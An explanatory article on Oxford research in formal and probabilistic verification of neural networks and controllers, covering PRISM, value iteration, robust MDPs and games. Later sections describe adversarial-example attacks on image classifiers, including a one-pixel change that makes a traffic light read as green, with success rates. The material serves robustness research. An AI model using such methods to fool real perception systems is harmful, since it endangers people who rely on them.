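# Probabilistic verification of neural networks and learning controllers at Oxford

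## The two Oxford groups and what a guarantee means

Formal verification uses algorithms to prove or refute that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have long used it on hardware, security protocols and distributed software. Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their rules down. Training fits a large set of numbers to example data, and the resulting network can be accurate on average but still fail on inputs that look almost identical to ones it handles well. Two research groups in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science try to prove statements about trained networks, controllers that contain networks, and agents that learn by trial and error. Many of these statements involve probabilities, since wheels slip and sensors are noisy.

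### Who does the work

Marta Kwiatkowska, who leads one of the groups, is Professor of Computing Systems at Oxford and also holds a post at the Polish Academy of Sciences, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*. Her earlier work concerned systems with random behaviour, such as communication protocols. The first objective of her later project, FUN2MODEL, is to develop automated techniques that guarantee the safety, robustness and fairness of decisions based on machine learning, according to CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*. The other objectives concern interactions among agents, including humans, which the project models as games.

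Alessandro Abate leads OXCAV, the Oxford Control and Verification group. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate*, he came to Oxford from control engineering at Delft, and his group's work reflects that background. OXCAV studies dynamical models, which describe how a system changes over time and may be "built from first principles or learnt from data". Its applications include smart energy and autonomous vehicles. In *Alessandro Abate*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he lists a programme on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and the learning method must come with a checkable assurance. He is cautious about existential risks in the same profile, calling it "perhaps draconian" to think of them already.

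David Parker has ties to both groups. He wrote the first version of PRISM, a program that verifies probabilistic systems, for his doctorate, and the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* lists him as her doctoral student from 1998 to 2002. According to his own web page, *David Parker*, he came to Oxford as a professor in September 2022 and still leads PRISM's development. The University of Oxford's *David Parker* also lists him as Deputy Head of Department for research. He is currently interested in verification when the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and he and Nobuko Yoshida also apply PRISM to AI that runs business processes, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

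The two groups work in the same building and write papers together. Abate and Kwiatkowska co-wrote *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (2024) with Wicker, Laurenti and others. In *Publications*, Parker lists a 2026 paper with Abate and Yannik Schnitzer on learning models whose probabilities are uncertain. Roughly, Kwiatkowska's group more often starts from the network, and Abate's from the physical process that a network has to control.

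### A classifier, and how to fool it

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score for each possible label. It computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. A final step called softmax usually rescales the scores to be positive and add up to one. The label with the highest score is the network's decision.

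Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two output scores, y₁ and y₂:

- z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (0.5, 0), both z₁ and z₂ equal 0.5, so z₃ is 2 and z₄ is 0.5. The scores are 2 and −4.5, and softmax turns them into about 99.85% and 0.15%. These percentages are rescaled scores, and nothing in the arithmetic relates them to how often the network is right.

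An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network's label changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed to green. The example comes from *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) by Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, whose search program needed no access to a network's weights and sometimes found a misclassified image in under a second. They concede that the example is somewhat artificial, because a real car's controller would also use other sensors. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also give a physical example, a road sign with a modified digit 3.

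To rule out such examples, one first has to say which alterations count. The usual choice is a perturbation region, which contains all inputs within some distance d of the original. Under the L∞ distance, no single pixel value may move by more than d. The L₂ distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and L₀ counts how many values differ. The choice matters because the one-pixel attack is small under L₀ but large under L∞ if the pixel goes from dark to bright green. The attack could therefore still succeed on a network with a proof covering all L∞ changes of up to 1% of the brightness scale. In her slides for FedCSIS (2023), a computing conference, Kwiatkowska calls these distances a proxy for similarity, and names scratches, weather and camera angle as other changes under which one might want a decision to stay the same.

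Testing every input is infeasible even for a small region. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image can stay the same or change by one grey level in either direction, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits.

### Systems that act over time

Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision, a robot makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) illustrates it with a robot on a grid of six squares. On one square the robot can go east or south-east. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability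 0.4.

A policy, or strategy, is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend only on the current state or also on the history, and it may be randomized. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so every event in the model has a definite probability.

The requirement usually concerns a whole run rather than a single moment. Temporal logic is a notation for such requirements, with operators for "always", "eventually", "in the next step" and "until". For example, the robot might have to stay off the hazard square until it reaches the goal, or reach the goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8. Verification checks that the requirement holds under every possible policy, which is the right test when an opponent might be making the choices. Synthesis looks for one policy under which the requirement holds, for the robot to follow.

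### Deterministic, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

People use the word "guarantee" for statements of quite different strength.

A deterministic guarantee means that no input in a given region fails. One is easy to prove for the toy network when both inputs range between −1 and 1. The score y₁ is the output of a ReLU, so it cannot be negative, and y₂ is minus a sum of ReLU outputs, so it cannot be positive. Hence y₁ is at least y₂ for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. The slightly stronger claim that the first label always scores strictly higher is false, because both scores are zero at (−1, 0).

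With a probabilistic guarantee, failure is possible, but its probability in this model is at most p. Suppose the robot must leave its square within two steps and its policy is to keep going east. It fails only if it stays put twice, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it succeeds with probability 0.84 and meets a requirement of 0.8. That result is exact for the model, but if the real floor is more slippery and the robot moves only half the time, the true probability of success is 0.75 and the robot misses the requirement, even though the proof is correct. The randomness can also be in the network instead of the world. For Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) defines safety as a bound on the probability, given the training data, that some input in the region changes the label.

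A statistical guarantee is a claim inferred from samples that holds with confidence 1−δ. Suppose engineers estimated the 0.6 from 1,000 attempts, of which 600 succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the true probability, the observed rate minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of attempts. For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) the correction is 0.048, so the true probability is at least 0.552. The two-step calculation then gives at least a 0.799 chance of leaving the square, just below the required 0.8. With 10,000 attempts at the same success rate, this lower bound rises to about 0.83, which meets the requirement.

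In that last result, 0.83 refers to the robot's next run, and 99% is the confidence that the data didn't mislead the engineers. That confidence assumes that the attempts were independent and that the floor will be the same as when they sampled it, and no calculation can check those assumptions. Conformal prediction, which Kwiatkowska's group uses to plan a robot's path among pedestrians, is also a statistical method. It uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction.

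### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always finds a proof when the property holds. A guarantee requires soundness, so a program that searches for adversarial examples and reports "safe" when it runs out of time cannot provide one. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

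The toy network shows how a method can be sound but incomplete. Its two scores never add up to more than zero, because y₁ + y₂ = −z₃ − z₄. A program that tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take, one layer at a time, finds that z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and then that y₁ lies between 0 and 8 and y₂ between −20 and 0. From these ranges the sum could be as high as 8, so the program has to return "unknown". The ranges leave out the fact that both scores depend on the same z₃. A complete method keeps track of such dependencies, which takes more computing time. Kwiatkowska and Zhang attribute the better scaling of incomplete methods to this kind of approximation.

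### What gets verified

The simplest thing to verify is a network on its own. The verifier checks whether one decision stays the same across a region of inputs, and it needs only the network's weights, the region and the property.

When a network runs in a feedback loop, its output affects its next input, so accuracy on single decisions is a poor guide to performance over many steps. A network that is right 99% of the time, independently on each image, has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 images without an error. But a car that misreads one frame may correct itself on the next, so neither figure measures how often the car crashes. To determine that, verification needs a model of the environment as well as the network. In Kwiatkowska's talk, this model may itself be learned. A program records what happens when a policy acts, fits a Bayesian neural network to the records, and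 uses that network to improve the policy.

A policy that is still being learned is even harder to verify because it keeps changing. A guarantee that the finished policy will satisfy the requirement is easy to confuse with a guarantee that the agent will do no damage during training, while it tries actions whose consequences it does not yet know. The agent could crash any number of times while learning and still meet the first guarantee.

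### From the model to the deployed system

All of these results have the form "model M satisfies requirement R". The deployed system always differs somewhat from M, and R is seldom exactly what the system's owners want. For every method that follows, we should therefore ask how useful a proof about M and R is for the deployed system.

In her talk, Kwiatkowska defines a network as locally robust if it gives every input in the region the same label as the original. A network that classifies the red light as green, and every nearby image as green too, satisfies that definition. Kwiatkowska and Zhang close this gap by requiring the true label, which a person has to supply. Ordinary software verification also depends on people. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about start-ups that want to use AI to prove programs correct, points out that someone must first write the specification,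 and that a verified program may still behave in ways its designers never anticipated.

A proof of local robustness covers only one photograph and images close to it, so a photograph of the next junction needs another proof. Because each proof takes a lot of computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety-critical or security-critical uses and less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere.

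Despite these objections, proofs are still useful in a narrower way. A proof rules out every failure of one described kind, which no amount of testing does, and a failed attempt at a proof often produces an input that breaks the system. Kwiatkowska claims no more than that. Her talk ends by listing what is missing, including methods that scale to complex architectures and handle changes defined by meaning instead of pixels. She also calls for validation and safety assurance alongside proofs, because verification alone is not enough.

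## Probabilistic model checking and the PRISM tool

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a formally stated property holds in a finite model of a system that behaves partly at random. It covers every state and every possible choice in the model, including rare runs that a simulation would probably miss. The two main tools are Storm and PRISM, which Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and Parker develop. Work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, according to PRISM (2024), and the tool now handles 12 types of probabilistic model.

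### Writing down the model and the question

Suppose a robot has to get through a doorway. It can rush (action a), which takes it through with probability 0.7, makes it crash with probability 0.1 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.2. Or it can creep (action b), for which the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.48. In PRISM's language the model is a few lines long:

```
mdp
module robot
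  x : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = at the doorway, 1 = through, 2 = crashed
  [a] x=0 -> 0.7:(x'=1) + 0.1:(x'=2) + 0.2:(x'=0);
  [b] x=0 -> 0.5:(x'=1) + 0.02:(x'=2) + 0.48:(x'=0);
  [done] x>0 -> true;
endmodule
label "goal" = x=1;
```

The word "mdp" declares a Markov decision process. A module is a component with its own variables, here a single x with three possible values. Each line inside it gives an action in square brackets, the condition for taking it, and the outcomes with their probabilities, where x' is the next value of x. Larger models have several modules running side by side, and a state of the whole model gives a value to every variable.

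The user writes the question as a separate property, in the temporal logic that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe. F means "eventually", G "always" and U "until", and the operator P refers to the probability that a requirement is met. A similar operator, R, handles expected costs such as time or energy. The property P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ] holds if the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 under every policy. Pmax=? [ F "goal" ] returns the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy achieves.

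The doorway example is small enough to solve by hand. If the robot always rushes, its chance p of getting through satisfies p = 0.7 + 0.2p, so p = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If it always creeps, p = 0.5/0.52, which is about 0.962. The answer to the first question is no, because a robot that always rushes falls short of 0.9. The answer to the second is about 0.962, and PRISM can also return the policy that achieves it.

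### From states to probabilities

PRISM first builds the state space by starting from the initial state and adding every state that some action can lead to, which gives three states here. It then analyses the model as a graph, ignoring how likely each move is. This finds the states from which no policy can reach the goal, such as the crashed state, and those from which success is certain. PRISM gets exact answers for both kinds without numerical computation.

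The remaining states need numbers. Let p(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s, and δ(s,a)(s') the probability that action a leads from s to s'. Then:

- p(s) = 1 if s is a goal state
- p(s) = 0 if no policy can reach the goal from s
- p(s) = maxₐ Σₛ' δ(s,a)(s') · p(s') otherwise

This is a fixed-point equation, since p appears on both sides. If it has several solutions, the smallest is the correct one. Linear programming can solve it, but most tools use value iteration because it scales better. Value iteration starts with p equal to 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly evaluates the right-hand side and uses the result as the new p. After k rounds, p(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps.

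The table below shows the rounds for the doorway. The columns for a and b give the value of taking each action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The last column is for a method described later.

| Round | Action a | Action b | Value (larger of the two) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.966 |
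| 4 | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.962 |

Rushing is better in the first two rounds, and creeping is better in every round after that. Rushing is the right choice for a robot with only one or two attempts left, because the 48% chance that creeping achieves nothing outweighs the extra risk of a crash from rushing. Creeping becomes better once the chance of succeeding later exceeds 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714. A program that stopped after two rounds would therefore give the wrong policy for a robot with unlimited time.

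More complicated requirements, such as "visit room 1, then room 2, and never enter the hazard zone", need memory, because the right move depends on whether the robot has already been in room 1. PRISM translates the formula for such a requirement into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress, and combines it with the model so that every state also records the automaton's position. The same numerical method then applies to the combined model. The worst-case complexity of the problem is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but only polynomial in the size of the MDP.

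### When to stop

Value iteration approaches the answer from below and in general never reaches it. It usually stops when a round changes no value by more than a threshold such as 10⁻⁶, but the remaining error can be much larger than that. If the robot repeats an action that leaves it in place with probability r, each round multiplies the remaining error by r, so a last change of d leaves an error of d·r/(1−r). This error is slightly less than d for creeping, but 999d for an action that leaves the robot in place 99.9% of the time.

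*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) showed the effect with a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248. Tightening the threshold to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who didn't know the answer could not have told how close either number was. Underestimates like these can be dangerous. If 0.75 had been the probability of an accident, the 0.7248 result would have passed a requirement of "at most 0.73", so the method is unsound. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), until a few years earlier no stopping rule with a guarantee existed even for this basic problem, and every tool relied on best effort.

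Interval iteration fixes this by adding a second sequence that approaches the true value from above. It starts with the value 1 wherever the goal might be reachable and applies the same equation. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. After six rounds in the table, the doorway's value is between 0.955 and 0.962.

The upper sequence can get stuck. Suppose the robot can also wait, which leaves it at the doorway with probability 1. If the upper bound there is 1, waiting also has value 1, so the bound stays at 1 even though a robot that only waits never gets through. The same thing happens in any end component, a set of states in which some policy can remain forever. Merging each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it fixes this. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games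 with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) explains that this works because all states in an end component have the same highest probability of reaching the goal.

Interval iteration can also be slow. On the small MDP that gave 0.7248, both tools needed about 300,000 rounds for a correct answer. Quatmann and Katoen's alternative tracks, for each state, the probability x of having reached the goal within k steps and the probability y of still being undecided. The smallest and largest values of x/(1−y) over the undecided states bound the true probability from below and above. For a robot that always creeps, the ratio after one step is 0.5/0.52, which is already the exact answer. Across 130 benchmark instances, the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration. Another variant, *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), guesses an upper bound and checks it. For the doorway, a guess of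 0.965 passes because one more round lowers it to 0.9632.

PRISM has offered interval iteration since version 4.4 in 2017. In 2018, both PRISM and Storm still used ordinary value iteration by default, so it is worth checking which method produced a published figure. Even a sound algorithm can give wrong results through rounding, because computers store most fractions inexactly. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this problem with a machine-checked proof that also covers the floating-point arithmetic.

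### When the probabilities are uncertain

The analysis so far assumes that creeping crashes 2% of the time. Suppose the true figure could be as high as 10%, with the extra 8 points coming out of the chance of staying put. In this worst case, creeping succeeds with probability 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, compared with 0.875 for rushing, so the policy that was best for the estimated probabilities is no longer the best choice.

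An interval MDP expresses this by giving a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. For creeping, the goal has probability 0.5, the crash a probability between 0.02 and 0.1, and staying put a probability between 0.4 and 0.48, with the three summing to 1. The value of a policy is its success probability under the worst choice within the ranges, and the robust policy is the one whose worst case is best. The fixed-point equation gains a minimum:

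p(s) = maxₐ min Σₛ' δ(s,a)(s') · p(s'), where the minimum runs over all probabilities δ(s,a) within the ranges.

For the doorway, taking the minimum assigns as much probability as possible to a crash, so the robust choice is to rush. If creeping actually crashes only 2% of the time, the robust policy gives up almost 9 percentage points. The two choices break even when creeping crashes about 7.1% of the time, so the engineers need to know only whether the true figure is below that.

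The ranges usually come from data. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) uses the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/γ)/(2N)) around each observed frequency after N trials, at confidence 1−γ. Suppose the engineers know the probabilities for rushing exactly, and trials of creeping produced the frequencies given above. At 99% confidence, with the error divided among the three outcomes, 100 trials give a margin of 0.18, and creeping's worst case is only 0.62. Creeping's worst case overtakes rushing after about 1,600 trials. The amount of data needed depends on how close the competing policies are.

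Most algorithms assume that the ranges are independent of one another, which keeps the computation tractable but can be too pessimistic. Parker's example is an underwater vehicle in an unknown ocean current. The same current affects the vehicle everywhere, but an interval MDP also allows combinations that no single current could produce. The resulting bound is still safe but may be much lower than the true value. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) presents a method for learning models that keep such dependencies, implemented as an extension of PRISM. Several policies can also perform equally well in the worst case but differently in milder conditions, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to choose among them.

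### Several players and hidden states

The PRISM-games extension replaces the imagined adversary of the robust equation with real players. In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, and the equation takes a maximum in one side's states and a minimum in the other's. A property specifies a coalition, for example robots 1 and 3, and the tool computes the highest probability with which they can reach their goals whatever the other robots do.

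In a concurrent stochastic game, all players choose their actions at once. This models two robots meeting in a corridor better than a turn-based game does, because each robot moves without knowing what the other is about to do. The best strategies may be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the value of a state is the value of a small table of payoffs. PRISM-games solves a linear program for this table in every state and every round, which Parker names as the main bottleneck.

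PRISM-games can analyse games in which the players are not opponents. For two robots crossing a grid from opposite corners, it can compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither robot gains by deviating alone. It looks for the equilibrium with the highest combined success, and on a 10-by-10 grid this did better than planning for the robots one after the other. Correlated equilibria, in which the players share a random signal, were 4 to 20 times faster to compute than Nash equilibria in Parker's experiments.

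In an ordinary MDP the policy sees the whole state, which can make an analysis unrealistic. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for example, a player who could see the secret code would win trivially. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) attaches an observation to every state, and the policy must choose actions from the observations alone. PRISM has supported POMDPs since 2021, and Parker still lists partial information among the open challenges.

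PRISM's news page and PRISM's download page give the dates of these additions:

| Release | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.4 | July 2017 | Interval iteration |
| PRISM-games 3.0 | May 2020 | Concurrent games, equilibria |
| PRISM 4.7 | March 2021 | POMDPs, better accuracy reporting |
| PRISM 4.8 | July 2023 | Interval MDPs and interval Markov chains |
| PRISM-games 3.2 | November 2023 | Correlated and fair equilibria |
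| PRISM 4.9 | August 2025 | Better import and export of models |
| PRISM 4.10 | January 2026 | A common binary format for models |
| PRISM 4.11 | October 2026 | Discounted rewards, linear programming for more MDPs |

Parker's publication list includes a 2026 paper with Angel He that combines these features by studying concurrent games whose probabilities are uncertain.

### Model sizes and case studies

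The largest models in this literature come from communication protocols. Before two Bluetooth devices can connect, they have to find each other while each hops among 32 radio frequencies, controlled by its own 28-bit clock. PRISM was used to compute the worst-case expected time for this discovery over 17,179,869,184 initial configurations, which exposed flaws in an earlier pen-and-paper analysis. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reports that the models had more than 10¹⁰ states. PRISM handled them with symbolic methods, which store a model as a compressed decision diagram and work well when the model is very regular, as it is for this protocol.

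Games are much smaller. Parker gives figures of about 6 million states for turn-based games, 3 million for concurrent games with opposed players and 2 million for equilibria. One turn-based game modelled a protocol in which households on a small electricity grid delay their consumption at random to avoid peaks. The researchers let groups of households in the model ignore the protocol and found that individuals gained by doing so. They then added a penalty and verified that it reversed the incentive.

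PRISM has also computed navigation policies for mobile robots, which ran for hundreds of hours in offices and care homes. In a trial at sea, underwater vehicles collecting data from sensors did better with PRISM's policies than with human-designed ones.

### Comparison with Storm

Storm comes from Joost-Pieter Katoen's group in Aachen and has been open source since 2017. It reads PRISM's modelling language, so users can often run the same model in both tools. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Hensel, Junges and colleagues report that Storm solved more benchmark instances than the other general-purpose tools in a 2019 comparison and was generally faster on them. They developed Storm, but the figures come from a competition report that Parker co-wrote.

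At that time Storm could not handle full linear temporal logic, real-time models or stochastic games, all of which PRISM or PRISM-games supported. The gap has since narrowed. Storm 1.9.0 added interval models and robust value iteration (Storm, 2024), and as of version 1.10.0 the Python interface can build PRISM's stochastic games (Storm, 2025). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents that interface as a main attraction because it lets researchers write new algorithms on top of Storm's data structures. Storm is therefore a natural first choice for a large, ordinary MDP, and PRISM-games for equilibria.

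### Where the method breaks

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. A robot with 100 possible positions and 100 battery levels has 10,000 states. Five such robots together have 10²⁰, and storing one eight-byte number for each state would take 800 million terabytes. Linear programming takes time polynomial in the number of states, which is still impractical for 10²⁰ states. Value iteration updates every undecided state in each round and may need many rounds.

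Symbolic storage helps only if the model is regular. A program can instead explore only the part of the model that matters for the result. It bounds the probability at every unexplored state between 0 and 1, and stops once the bounds for the initial state are close. How much this helps depends on the model. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the partial-exploration tool PET beat Storm on only one benchmark, where exploring a very small part of the model was enough. Simulation avoids storing the states, but its guarantees are statistical, and it works best when the model contains no choices.

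Each computation also covers only one model of a fixed size. For example, in 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting arrangement makes one self-repairing ring of computers slowest to recover. PRISM confirmed the conjecture for particular ring sizes, but a proof for all sizes took more than ten years.

For systems that contain neural networks, the larger obstacle is obtaining a finite model. A network that steers a vehicle turns real-valued sensor readings into real-valued commands, and neither its weights nor its training data list states with transition probabilities. Dividing the continuous quantities into cells gives a finite model, but six quantities with 100 cells each already produce 10¹² states, and a proof about the model holds for the original system only if the model accounts for everything that happens inside a cell. Radu Calinescu and colleagues instead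 treat a perception network's mistakes as another source of uncertainty in the model, and have applied this to mobile robots and to a system that monitors drivers' attention. The guarantee depends on how well the estimated error rates match those in use.

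## How far an image can be changed before its label changes

Image classifiers are also hard to verify because they lack a usable finite model. Between 2016 and 2020, Kwiatkowska and her co-authors developed several ways to use a finite search to find how far a given image can change before the network gives it a different label. Bound propagation, which the next section describes, has since replaced these methods for most purposes, but later work still uses the distance they were meant to compute.

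### The maximum safe radius

The maximum safe radius of an image is the distance from it to the nearest adversarial example. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define it within a search limit d. For an image α, a network N and a distance Lₖ:

MSR(α) = min { ‖α − α′‖ₖ : ‖α − α′‖ₖ ≤ d and N(α′) ≠ N(α) }

If no image within distance d has a different label, we know only that the radius is greater than d. In a variant, only images with one particular wrong label count, such as red lights that the network classifies as green.

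An image here is a list of n values between 0 and 1, with one value per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. If δᵢ is the change in the i-th value, the distances introduced earlier can be written as follows, together with L₁:

- L₀ = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L₁ = Σ|δᵢ|
- L₂ = √(Σδᵢ²)
- L∞ = max|δᵢ|

They rank the same changes very differently, as these examples for a 28-by-28 greyscale image show:

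| Change | L₀ | L₂ | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| The digit moves one pixel sideways, which flips 40 pixels between black and white | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

The radius therefore depends on how distance is measured as well as on the network. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and a margin, the lead of the top score over the next one, of 1. The margin falls by 3 for each unit of change in one input and by 4 for each unit in the other. Changing both inputs by 1/7 reduces the margin to zero, so the radius is about 0.14 under L∞. It is 0.2 under L₂, 0.25 under L₁ (where it is best to change only the more sensitive input) and 1 under L₀. The radius of a deep network can't be calculated this way because the network's sensitivity varies across the input space.

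Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the radius. Wu and colleagues show that a network's label for a traffic sign switches from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" after a change with an L₂ distance of 0.88, which is less than the distance for turning one value from black to white. The radius for that sign is therefore at most 0.88, and could be smaller. Only a lower bound guarantees that the label stays the same within a given distance, and it is much harder to obtain. Kwiatkowska and Zhang say that computing the radius exactly is intractable, so the methods below approximate it or test a region of a chosen size.

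### Layer-by-layer search

The earliest of these methods is DLV, a tool that Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) present in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. The user chooses an image, a region around it and a set of manipulations, which are small steps such as raising or lowering a value by a fixed amount. DLV applies these steps in every combination until it leaves the region, and checks the label after each step.

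This search rules out every adversarial example only if the steps are minimal, meaning that checking the two ends of a step is enough to detect any change of label between them. On 8-bit images, steps of one grey level meet this condition, but there are far too many combinations to try. DLV therefore also works on the hidden layers, whose values the network computes on the way to its answer. The region in each layer must cover the region in the layer before, and a sequence of smaller steps must reproduce each step from that previous layer. Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, finds regions and step sizes that meet these requirements. If the label changes, DLV converts the altered hidden values back into an image. Otherwise it moves on to the next layer.

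DLV can miss a change of label if its steps are too large. In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, then examined a square around one input. DLV tested the centre and eight points around it and found the same label at all nine, although part of the square was on the other side of the network's boundary. It found the change when it used finer steps in the first hidden layer.

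For larger networks, DLV changes only some of the hidden values, namely those furthest from the layer's average:

| Images | Network parameters | Hidden values that DLV could change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 | Label change for most images, within several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,250,858 | 500 | Adversarial examples in anything from seconds to 20 minutes |
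| ImageNet (large photographs, VGG16 network) | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | One street sign changed label after 6,346 changes, another kept its label |

The street sign that kept its label is "safe" only for those 20,000 values and the chosen step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether steps are minimal is intractable, and in practice they use a looser condition with an adjustable precision. DLV was middling when used simply as an attack. It changed the label of 98% of 500 MNIST images, but the JSMA attack, which uses the network's derivatives to pick pixels, succeeded on 99% with changes less than half as large on average under L₂.

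### Image features and a two-player game

Wicker and colleagues, who produced the one-pixel attack on the red traffic light, use the image instead of the network to guide which pixels to change. They use SIFT, an older computer-vision algorithm that finds keypoints, which are spots lighter or darker than their surroundings at several scales. Their program places a bell-shaped probability distribution over each keypoint, wider for large keypoints and with more weight for strong ones, so it is most likely to change pixels in prominent parts of the image.

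The search is a game between two players. The first picks a keypoint, the second picks a pixel near it and makes it lighter or darker, and they repeat this until the label changes or the image is too far from the original. The reward is one divided by the distance, so smaller changes score higher. In the experiments, the players cooperate.

Monte Carlo tree search, known from programs that play board games, looks for good moves by building a tree of altered images with the original at the root. In each iteration it follows a branch to its end, favouring branches that have scored well or rarely been tried. It then adds the next possible moves, plays random moves until the game ends, and credits the reward to every image along the branch.

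Wicker and colleagues ran it for one minute on each of 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared the average number of changed values with published figures for JSMA and for the optimisation-based attack of Carlini and Wagner:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Game with tree search | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA (two versions) | 17 and 20 | 25 and 20 |

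The 5.8 is a number of pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, so the comparable figure is between 5.8 and 17.4 colour values. The game-based method may therefore have done better on CIFAR-10.

The traffic-light network had won a public challenge with an accuracy above 90% on dashboard photographs, each made up of 37,632 values. On average, changing 4.85 of these values altered the label, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. When the program searched for changes that would produce the label "green", it succeeded on all 500 images that the network did not already classify as green, changing 3.23 values on average.

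Other researchers had argued that such attacks matter little for cars because they stop working when the camera moves. Wicker and colleagues printed one adversarial image of traffic lights and photographed it from several angles and distances. A different network, YOLO, still misidentified the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. This shows that an attack can still work when the camera moves, but one image is not enough to tell how often that happens.

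In theory the game also gives a guarantee, because once tree search has explored the whole tree, it has found the best adversarial example among the images it can reach. The researchers estimated the size of the tree at roughly 1000²⁰ for small images and 50000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet. In practice the program stops when its best result has not improved for a set number of iterations, and that result is an upper bound on the radius. The researchers reported finding many unstable networks but no safe ones.

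### How a finite grid can prove something about a continuous region

Testing points proves nothing about the inputs between them unless there is a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. Lipschitz continuity provides this limit, because a score is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that moving the input by a distance r never changes the score by more than K·r. Wu and colleagues note that the common types of layer, including ReLU, convolution and softmax, all have this property. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the constant also provides a way to ensure that steps are minimal, which DLV lacked.

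Suppose the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 10 under L∞, and a grid with spacing 0.1 covers the region. Every image in the region is then within 0.05 (half the spacing) of a grid point, so its margin is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 lower than at that point. If every grid point has the original label with a margin of at least 0.6, the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the region. Every image in the region therefore has the original label, including the images that were not tested.

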